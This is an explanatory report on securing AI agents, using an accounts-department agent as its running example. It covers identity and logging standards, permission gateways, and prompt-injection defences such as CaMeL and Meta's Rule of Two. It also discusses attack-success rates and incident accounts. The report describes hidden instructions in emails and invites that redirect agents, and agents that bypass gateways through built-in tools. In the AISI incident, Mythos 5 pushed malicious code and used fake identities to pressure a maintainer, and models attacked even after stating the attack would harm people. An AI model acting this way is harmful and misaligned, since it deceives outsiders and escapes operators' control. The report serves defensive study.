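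In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Products contribute to the problem. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud, and found that the service can attribute each call to the agent's service role but not to the person the agent is working for.

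Kodathala's system makes tampering with the log easier to detect. Every entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone able to rewrite the whole database could rebuild the chain undetected, unless the firm keeps the latest hash somewhere else.

Detailed logs record people as well as agents. Flanagan (2026) raised this issue in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after identifying agents was a recurring theme at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Flanagan asked what identifying agents would mean for the people they act for. In the accounts department, a log meant to explain the agent's payments would also show which clerk asked for what, and when. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting sensitive fields and limiting who can read them and for how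 long.

Regular reviews matter because an agent's access can grow without any change to its code. If someone adds a new tool to the accounts agent, or a tool's provider changes what an existing one does, the agent can do things its owner never considered. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval or narrower permissions after each such change.

When a firm no longer needs an agent, CoSAI requires the firm to cancel the agent's identity and tokens, erase its private keys, and withdraw any authority it has passed on. Surapani and colleagues distinguish suspending an agent from retiring it, and would keep its records in both cases. Deleting the agent's whole entry would make it impossible to tell which agent made old payments. Security teams may also need to cut off access in an emergency, sometimes because of a warning from another product.

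### The standards NIST proposes to reuse

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which it published in February 2026, proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Four of them correspond to steps in the life of an agent identity:

| Standard | What it does | Possible use for the accounts agent |
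|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Defines how systems issue tokens for limited access | The agent reads invoices without the clerk's password |
| OpenID Connect | Adds proof of who has signed in | The agent's application knows which clerk is asking |
| SPIFFE | Gives each running program a cryptographic identity | The accounting system can confirm that the request came from the approved program |
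| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | The firm removes the agent's accounts everywhere when it retires the agent |

None of these is enough on its own. SCIM can delete an account but doesn't check identities or permissions, while SPIFFE identifies a program but not the clerk it is working for. MCP already relies on OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft in August, according to Surapani and colleagues. MCP's own rules cover the connection between an agent's application and a tool server, but don't pass the clerk's original task beyond it.

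Booth and colleagues left many design choices open, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, how to link an agent's action to the person who approved it, and how to protect logs from tampering. They also asked what should happen when an agent combines information from several sources, because a user with access to each source might not be entitled to see the combined result. The first phase of the proposed project would cover agents inside organisations but not unknown agents from outside, such as a supplier's agent that contacts the accounts department.

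The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The centre has since released a summary and still accepts comments on the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series that began with the August post. The centre intends to produce a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratories, but the project page still describes the project as potential. Firms have a list of promising standards, but NIST has not yet demonstrated that they work together for agents.

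### Cross App Access

A clerk might want an AI assistant to read documents in another company's application. Normally, she would approve each connection on a consent screen, and her firm's administrators might never learn about it. Cross App Access moves that decision to the firm's identity provider, the service that signs employees in to their applications.

Okta (2026) describes three participants: the requesting app (here, the assistant), the resource app that holds the data (the document application), and the identity provider. After the clerk signs in, the assistant asks the identity provider for permission to reach the document application. The provider checks the administrators' policy and issues a signed statement called an Identity Assertion Authorization Grant. The assistant presents this statement to the document application, which checks it and issues a limited access token. In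 Okta's *Add Cross App Access to Your OIDC Requesting Application* (2026), the assistant starts this exchange with a refresh token, a longer-lived token it received when the clerk signed in.

According to Auth0, which Okta owns, central control removes repeated consent screens and lets administrators see how applications share data. Employees no longer have to judge each connection, but a mistake in the central policy could affect everyone.

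Okta is the identity provider with documented support. Okta reports that it is the featured provider in an Anthropic test programme whose customers include HubSpot, Ramp and Webflow. Auth0's setup guide is also written for customers who use Okta. WorkOS's *Cross App Access (XAA)* explains that any identity provider can implement the underlying method because it is an open IETF draft.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Zoom supports Cross App Access both as a requesting app and as a resource app, and that the official MCP developer kits for TypeScript and Java include it. This support does not help a firm whose identity provider cannot issue the grants. Okta opened its wider agent platform to rival identity providers in May, but those rivals do not necessarily support Cross App Access.

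### Where to check permission

A firm can check an agent's request inside the agent's own software, at a gateway, or at the resource (the system that holds the data or carries out the action). According to Surapani and colleagues, checks close to the resource are harder to bypass than checks close to the model, but have less information about the task.

| Place | What the check can use | How it can fail |
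|---|---|---|
| In the agent's software | The clerk's request, earlier steps and the proposed tool call | A call can take another route, or an attacker can take over the software |
| At a gateway | The token, the tool and the details of the call | It may not know why the agent made the call, and sees only traffic sent through it |
| At the resource | The token, the record and the operation | It may see only a valid credential |

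In the review's example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and hidden text in one invitation tells it to send salary information to an outside address. If a gateway in front of the email service can check only the token, which is valid, and the recipient's address, it must either block all outside email or let this message through. Software that coordinates the agent's steps can distinguish the user's request for a summary from the invitation's instruction to send email, if it has recorded where each came from. But if a sub-agent contacts the email service directly, only a check at the service itself is sure to catch the message. The review therefore recommends checks in several places.

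Kodathala argues that the main decision about what an agent may do should be made on a separate machine, where the agent cannot read or change the rules. In aiAuthZ, each user's software combines a secret key with the message, the time and a single-use number to produce a code, which the gateway verifies. Text in an email may be written as if it came from the finance director, but it does not carry the director's code, so the gateway applies the permissions of the last user it verified.

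Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight scenarios, most of which involved someone without authority asking for a dangerous action. Fable 5 refused in every scenario, but Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, attempted the action in half of them. No dangerous call got past the gateway. Kodathala acknowledges that this was partly inevitable, because the policy reserved those tools for the owner and the test treated every caller as someone else. The result is still useful because it shows that the outcome no longer depended on which model the firm had chosen.

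A second test used simulated banking tasks and two models. The gateway stopped all seven tool calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes. However, none of the attacks had achieved its goal without the gateway, so there was little room for improvement. The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that the models completed fell from 100% to 80%. An accounts department regularly takes on new suppliers, so staff would need a quick way to add them to the approved list.

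A gateway provides no protection if the agent can bypass it. When Kodathala left the built-in tools switched on in two agent programs, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. The paper recommends disabling the built-in tools, restricting the agent's network so that all traffic passes through the gateway, and keeping the agent's credentials in the broker.

### When a trusted agent makes a bad request

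In the banking test, the list of known payees blocked the attacker's requests, and verifying the user contributed nothing. The hostile text took effect while the agent was working for a legitimate user, so the attacker's requests carried that user's identity. The same thing would happen if a supplier's email misled the accounts agent during the clerk's task. The token would be valid and both names in it would be correct, because identity controls verify who is acting, not whether the user wants the action.

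An agent with permission to read each of several sources may still reveal something confidential by combining them. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits such combinations according to the user's original task.

Identity controls are useful because they still limit an agent after it has been deceived. During the Harlow Paper task, a misled agent could propose a payment of up to $3,200, but it could not change bank details, email another supplier or approve its own proposal. Surapani and colleagues argue that the severity of a prompt injection depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, not on how sophisticated the hostile text is.

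The logs would also show which agent proposed the payment and which clerk had started the task, so the firm could suspend the agent and check its other proposals. They would not prove that the clerk wanted that particular payment, because she asked for a result and the model chose the steps. For payments and other serious actions, Surapani and colleagues would therefore have a person approve the exact request after seeing the amount, the recipient and the sources that influenced it.

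## What can prompt-injection defences stop?

Identity controls limit what an agent can do after hostile text has misled it. Prompt-injection defences are meant to keep the text from misleading the agent, or from affecting its actions if it does. A company can use a model trained to ignore embedded instructions. It can also mark outside text, filter it with a classifier, ask a person to approve risky actions, or design the system so that outside text cannot choose an action. All but the last of these defences depend on a model or a person making the right judgement every time. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes system design as one of the most promising ways to get firm guarantees, because it can work even if the model remains vulnerable.

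### Training the model

A developer can train a model on texts that contain embedded commands and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. Kim and colleagues describe two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, which teach a model to keep following its original instructions when later text contradicts them. Another method teaches the model to rank the developer's standing instructions above both the user's message and any outside text.

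OpenAI has automated part of this work with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red's attacks while preserving its ability to complete legitimate tasks.

Training the model to resist hostile text is convenient for a firm that buys its model from someone else, because its staff do not have to change how they work. But training only makes the model less likely to obey such text. Kim and colleagues add that the research has mostly covered simple conflicts between the developer's instructions, the user's request and a tool's result. It has not dealt with harder cases, such as a malicious tool whose output overrides the results of other tools.

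### Marking and filtering outside text

Marking makes outside text easier for the model to identify. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that spotlighting marks or encodes outside text, while sandwich prompting repeats the user's request after it. Both methods are easy to add to an existing agent, but they help only if the model uses the marks, and Ye and colleagues found that it does not do so reliably.

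A filter inspects text separately from the agent. An input filter might be a small model that reads each supplier's email first and either blocks it or deletes the suspicious passage. It can also be a fixed rule, such as a list of websites that the agent may read. An output filter checks the agent's replies and tool calls, so it can catch an attack that looked harmless in the input. It takes more time and computing power than an input filter because the model has to finish first. Microsoft combines spotlighting with a filter called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

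Filters both miss attacks and raise false alarms. Kim and colleagues attribute many false alarms to the lack of a clear boundary between safe and unsafe instructions. For example, an outside message with the instruction "please pay into our new account from June" could be an attack, but honest suppliers also send such messages. A filter that blocked all of them would delay ordinary business.

The opposite mistake, letting an attack through, can matter even if it is rare in tests. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a filter with a 99% detection score is useless as a security control because attackers will look for the 1% it misses.

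Many published scores also overstate how well defences work. Researchers usually test a defence against a fixed set of hostile texts, and a filter can do well by recognising features of those texts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using both fixed attacks and attacks that adapted to earlier successes and failures. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running the older model GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Five of the ten defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks on this agent close to zero, but only one of those five, Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, did the same against adaptive attacks. Other researchers have also defeated many published defences with adaptive attacks.

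Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the outside text requested. "Deal with Harlow Paper's email" is therefore a riskier request than "propose payment of Harlow Paper's March invoice, for $3,200". The precise request gives the agent less reason to look for instructions in the email, and gives a check outside the model something definite to compare with the agent's actions.

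### Asking a person

An agent can pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. Coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex do this before they write files or run commands. Kim and colleagues describe three common choices: allow the action once, always allow it, or never allow it. They recommend that the request explain the action, its risks and its possible consequences.

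This works well for a few important decisions. An accounts clerk who sees the supplier, the amount and a warning that the account number is new has a fair chance of catching a fraudulent payment. But frequent requests wear people down, and Willison notes that even experts can be fooled when tired, such as the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Some researchers have tried to reduce the number of requests by training a model to predict the user's decisions. This saves time, but it replaces some of those decisions with the model's guesses. For payments, a fixed rule is safer, such as the one described earlier that holds any payment to an account not on file.

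### Six ways to keep outside text from choosing actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers at IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action that could do harm. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can reliably meet this standard, because such agents need powerful tools and the freedom to decide what to do next. They therefore propose six design patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

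| Pattern | How it works | What it could look like in the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | A clerk asks a question, and the model selects "show overdue invoices" |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | The agent plans to read an email and draft a reply, so the email cannot add a payment |
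| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer for each attachment is only "invoice" or "not an invoice" |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text without tools | The planning model handles an account number by its label and never sees the number |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | The program reads an email, extracts an amount and proposes a payment |
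| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's message once it has served its purpose | A supplier asks a chatbot about a payment, and the model writing the answer sees only the payment record |

One of the paper's examples is an agent that searches a company's files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In a simple design, instructions hidden in one malicious file could make the agent collect other documents and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The malicious file can still cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same with a fake invoice and no injection.

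Some patterns block more than others. Under plan-then-execute, a hostile email cannot add a tool call, but it can change the wording of a reply the agent had already planned to send. The action-selector prevents this because the model never reads the email, but that also makes it useless for answering email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten kinds of agent, from a customer-service chatbot to a software engineering agent, and often combined several. For email and calendar assistants, they considered plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute.

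### CaMeL and the accounts agent

CaMeL is the best-known example of code-then-execute. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on the dual-LLM pattern that Willison proposed two years earlier. Willison's planning model never reads outside text, so an attacker cannot give it instructions. But the researchers found that an attacker could still corrupt the data that the other model extracts for it. If hostile text causes that model to return the wrong bank account number, the planning model passes the number on without seeing it.

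CaMeL deals with this by recording where every piece of data came from. Suppose a clerk asks the accounts agent to propose payment of the invoice in Harlow Paper's latest email. The privileged model, which does the planning, reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program, which might look like this:

```
email = latest_email(sender="Harlow Paper")
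invoice = quarantined_model("Find the amount and bank account", email)
propose_payment("Harlow Paper", invoice.amount, invoice.account)
```

A separate piece of software, called an interpreter, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email, stores it and labels it as outside data. The privileged model still does not see it.
2. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns an amount and an account number in a fixed format. This model has no tools, so it cannot act on a command hidden in the email.
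3. It labels both answers as untrusted, because they came from the email.
4. Before it runs the payment tool, it checks the labels against the firm's policy. The policy might allow the proposal only if the account is on file for Harlow Paper and the amount matches an open invoice.
5. If the details pass, it submits the proposal. Otherwise, it blocks the proposal or asks the clerk.

A hidden command to email the firm's supplier list to a stranger would fail because the program has no step that sends email. Hidden text could still cause the quarantined model to return a criminal's account number, but the policy check in step 4 would catch it.

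The labels show where a value came from, not whether it is correct. In a worked example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an email address that the quarantined model took from a message stays untrusted even though the agent sends the right text. Likewise, a genuine change of bank account would need someone's approval.

Outside text can also influence which of the program's existing branches runs. When the clerk tells the agent to pay the invoice if it is overdue and otherwise send a reply, a false date in the email could determine which it does. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering". It cannot add a new action, but a firm still has to make sure every branch is safe.

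Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation and states that prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage such rules, because he still finds access policies difficult after twenty years of working on application security. An accounts department has an advantage because it probably already has rules about who can be paid and how much.

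CaMeL can also improve privacy. Extracting an amount from an email is easier than planning a task, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the firm's own computers. The company that supplies the larger planning model then never receives the email.

### The cost in completed tasks

An agent is less flexible when it has to plan before reading. A normal agent can change its approach after reading an unusual invoice, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle information it has not seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of what each tool returns before CaMeL could complete a reasonable number of tasks.

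CaMeL still lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average in a test of 112 multi-step professional tasks. The test used five models and a coordinating agent with four sub-agents. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points, which suggests that the loss shrinks as models become better at planning and writing code.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a worse result for CaMeL in different tests. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. The gap may partly reflect the setup, because SecureClaw's developers were comparing CaMeL with their own product and had to adapt CaMeL's code to their tests. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, because it may have to write a program, correct errors in it and call the quarantined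 model several times.

Using CaMeL for each agent does not fully protect a group of agents. When one agent passes text from an email to another as part of an instruction, the second agent's planning model treats the whole message as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues developed an extension, multi-CaMeL, that sends instructions and outside data separately and keeps the labels attached. They tested five models on 949 attack cases each, and the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers switched off all data policies, so the results measure how well the design stops attackers from adding actions, not how well policies catch false account numbers.

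Few agents seem to use this kind of protection yet. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents and found none that tracked where data came from and limited where it could go. They warn that with cautious labelling, the "untrusted" label can spread to almost everything, leaving the agent able to do very little. Microsoft has developed its own information-tracking system, FIDES, which PYMNTS lists among the company's defences.

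### Meta's Rule of Two

Many firms will not rebuild their agents around CaMeL. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a developer can apply to an existing design. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change something or communicate with the outside world.

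An agent should have at most two of three abilities in one session: reading text an attacker could have written, accessing something valuable, and sending that out or acting on it. A serious attack usually needs all three. If the agent needs all three for its task, a person or another reliable check should supervise it.

The accounts agent has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' emails (A), opens financial records (B), and can propose payments and send replies (C). The firm could remove A by letting the agent read only email from trusted senders, but an attacker might have taken over a trusted supplier's mailbox. Without B, the agent couldn't look up invoices. The practical choice is to restrict C by having a person approve the agent's actions. The finance team already approves payments, but under Meta's rule someone should also check the replies, because a reply could send confidential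 records to an attacker.

An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet first, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An accounts agent could research a new supplier this way.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other precautions. It does not prevent ordinary mistakes, excessive permissions or misleading answers, and it fails if a person approves an action without reading the warning. Some useful agents cannot easily follow it, such as one that works in the background when nobody is available to approve its actions. Meta is researching whether another AI system could supervise such agents, but security would then depend again on a model's judgement, which the rule is meant to avoid.

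### Signed requests

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) places checks at four boundaries: prompts, tools, data and the stored context of a conversation. The system rejects any operation that crosses a boundary unless it has a valid cryptographic signature and satisfies the firm's policy. A department can add restrictions to this policy but cannot remove any. A policy can also require proof of an earlier step. For example, it could let the accounts agent export supplier data only after another program has signed a record confirming that it removed the personal details.

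In 174 test cases, the system blocked every violation without blocking any legitimate operations. This is strong evidence that the checks work as designed, but the firm still has to write a suitable policy. A signature, like a valid access token, does not show that a request is wise, so a weak policy would still let a misled agent's proposal through. The design also assumes that attackers cannot bypass the checks or take over the services that store the policies. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, so independent tests would be useful.

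### Attack rates in 2026

AI companies now publish measurements of how often injections succeed against their models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the GPT-6 Astra system card gives that model's results. VentureBeat, the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cite Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models. Some of the tests come from the security firm Gray Swan, whose researchers also ran a large public prompt-injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

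| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated test of hostile text in outside content | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated test of hostile text in outside content | Average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
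| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, against an attacker that adapted | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
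| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The rates have fallen quickly. Astra's is about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan test is lower than Opus 4.8's 5.5%. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

These percentages do not measure a firm's chance of being attacked successfully, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's figures. They depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it operated a graphical interface, so results from an agent that works like a firm's own are more useful to it. The percentages also depend on the attacker. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so Astra may do worse against attackers who use other methods.

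An attacker can send more than one email, so the number of attempts matters. In an earlier Gray Swan test, strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured 63% is lower, which suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, so a firm cannot calculate its risk from the single-attempt rate alone.

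### Can better models solve the problem?

Some security specialists regard injection as a lasting property of language models that firms can only contain. Meta calls it "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point to a similar problem in image recognition, where researchers have tried for more than a decade to stop slightly altered pictures from fooling models. In adaptive tests, defences that looked complete against known attacks failed against new ones, which supports this view. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), on the security blog mbgsec, welcomed Meta's hard boundaries and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said injection could be fixed.

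The evidence for better training is the fall in attack success rates. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. On that result alone, adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would reduce the number of tasks completed without improving security. But the researchers caution that these attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and that large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks on every leading model it covered.

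Blocking every attack in a test can still leave considerable doubt about how well a defence works. If attacks could succeed in 1% of browser scenarios, a test of 129 scenarios would still show no successful attacks about 27% of the time.

The companies with the best results have also been cautious. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. PYMNTS reported that an adaptive attacker's 1% success rate in Anthropic's tests still represented "meaningful risk".

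Training has made successful injections much rarer, but nobody has shown that a determined attacker will always fail. How much that matters depends on what the agent can do. If the accounts agent only drafts replies for a clerk to edit, a well-trained model and a filter may be enough, because the clerk can correct an occasional bad draft. If the agent can make payments, which are hard to reverse, the firm should also limit them with a rule that is enforced outside the model and that no email can change.

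## How are rogue agents detected and stopped?

A rule outside the model helps against hostile email, agents planted by an attacker, and ordinary agents that find a harmful way to finish an ordinary task. The blueprints address all three with runtime controls. In July 2026, two groups of agents under evaluation acted against outside organisations, and the institutions responsible have published accounts of which controls were missing or failed.

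### Redirected, planted or misbehaving

A redirected agent is following hostile text it has read. The evidence is in that text, so filters and labels on outside text may catch the attack. Comparing the agent's tool calls with the user's request may also catch it. Once staff have removed the text, including any copy in the agent's memory, they may be able to use the same agent again.

A planted agent has served the attacker from the start. It might be an unregistered program that someone connected to the accounting system, or an approved agent whose model contains a backdoor. Software that learns an agent's usual behaviour is poor at detecting planted agents, because it may learn the harmful behaviour as normal. Registration and fingerprint checks work better, but a fingerprint only confirms that the firm is running the model it approved. If that model already had a backdoor, the firm has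 to rely on limits on what the agent can access.

An agent that misbehaves without being attacked can pass all of these checks. The only evidence may be its actions and the text it writes while deciding what to do.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or controls, and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. The agencies regard an agent that obeys a prompt injection or a backdoor as following instructions, so they don't treat either as the primary cause of a control incident.

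A clerk who notices a strange payment proposal will not know at first which kind of agent made it, and the kinds can overlap. In the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, agents left messages for one another, and OpenAI found that reading them drew other agents away from their tasks, even though no attacker had written the messages. The first response therefore has to work whatever the cause.

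### Where the runtime controls sit

Isolated execution means running the agent's code in a sandbox, a closed compartment with no access to the rest of the computer. A malicious attachment that takes over the accounts agent's file reader should then not reach the finance team's other files. Some sandboxes share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is harder to escape. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for its high-risk or untrusted model code.

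Firms can limit outgoing traffic at the edge of the sandbox, on the wider network, or both. The strictest limit is an allowlist, which blocks every destination the firm hasn't named. The accounts agent might be able to reach only the language model, the mail server and the accounting system. It could not upload records to a stranger's website, but it could still email them, because its job requires the mail server. Someone also has to test the limits from inside. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which agents were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet.

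A gateway between the agent and its tools can apply fixed rules to each call or have a second model assess it. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's Codex, a second model examines calls that need elevated permissions and blocks risky ones or asks the user.

Other software compares an agent's behaviour with its stated purpose. It usually runs separately from the agent, using logs, and can detect a harmful sequence even if every step was permitted. For example, the accounts agent may have permission to read any supplier's invoices, but reading all of them at midnight does not fit a request about Harlow Paper. Some monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it acts. A monitor that only reads logs will often send an alert after the damage is done, unless the firm connects it to something that can pause the agent.

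A kill switch can cancel an agent's tokens through the identity system, stop its program on the platform, or cut its network connections. Cancelling tokens is quick, but the program keeps running and can use any other credentials it has found. A switch that works only through the identity system is therefore weak against agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, which used other people's credentials that had been exposed on the internet.

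### CrowdStrike and NVIDIA's blueprint

The "Secure-by-Design AI Blueprint", which CrowdStrike announced with NVIDIA on 16 March 2026, combines several of these controls. NVIDIA supplies OpenShell, an open-source program that runs agents in isolated sandboxes and enforces policies on them. CrowdStrike would add Falcon, its platform for detecting attacks, to monitor the agent, the machine it runs on and the accounts it uses.

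Suppose the accounts agent ran on a DGX Spark, one of NVIDIA's desktop AI computers. OpenShell would confine the agent to a sandbox. One Falcon product would inspect each prompt, reply and action in real time, another would monitor activity on the computer, and a third would limit which data and services the agent could use. If a supplier's email misled the agent into running an unfamiliar program, the sandbox might contain the program, the policy might forbid it, or the monitor on the computer might detect it.

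Most of this was a plan when the companies announced it:

| Part | What it would control | Status in the March announcement |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA OpenShell | The agent's sandbox and the policies on it | Described as an existing open-source product |
| Falcon AI Detection and Response | Every prompt, response and action | "Will integrate" with OpenShell |
| Falcon Endpoint Security | The desktop machine that runs the agent | "Will secure" local agents |
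| Falcon Cloud Security | Research agents built on NVIDIA's AI-Q design and run in the cloud | "Will protect" them |
| Falcon Next-Gen Identity Security | Local agents' access to data and services | "Will deliver" identity management |
| Intent-aware controls | How an agent plans and carries out a task | Still in development |

The announcement gives no release dates for the integrations and no test results. It also describes Falcon's protection of local agents in the present tense in one paragraph ("extends protection") and in the future tense in a later one. A buyer could not tell from the announcement which Falcon features already worked with OpenShell. According to the closing legal notice, actual results may differ materially from the statements about the blueprint and its benefits.

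Controls on intent are the least developed, but also the most relevant to an agent that misbehaves by itself. Sandboxes and access policies can stop actions that are forbidden in advance, but controls on intent would have to judge whether a permitted action serves the task. The companies say that these controls will govern how agents plan, but don't explain how. The announcement also doesn't describe a kill switch.

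Combining two companies' products could still be worthwhile, because a monitor on the surrounding computer may detect an agent that escapes its sandbox through a flaw. OpenAI has been adding sensors of this kind since July. The benefit depends on how separate the products are. CrowdStrike describes Falcon as built directly into OpenShell, so a firm would need to check whether an agent that took control of OpenShell could also stop Falcon from detecting it.

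### An open connection at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, running it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

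In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It was trying to solve the challenge, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

AISI had left out or switched off several controls. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. The agents' instructions did not prohibit deceiving people or using the internet connection in this way. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

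No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. But the agents could reach the internet from inside the sandbox, so it did not protect outsiders. People outside AISI were the last defence. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its alert and found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

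AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised its test design, and was able to resume most of its evaluations, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published later that month, concluded that a test environment has to prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

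### When the agent's reasons are false

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this mistaken belief explained what it did.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

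After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section explicitly ordering it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A clear prohibition therefore reduced attacks much more than evidence of harm did.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had stated that doing so would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question, as the researchers found clear evidence of this gap between statements and actions in just three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be undergoing an alignment test, so it might behave differently in real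 use.

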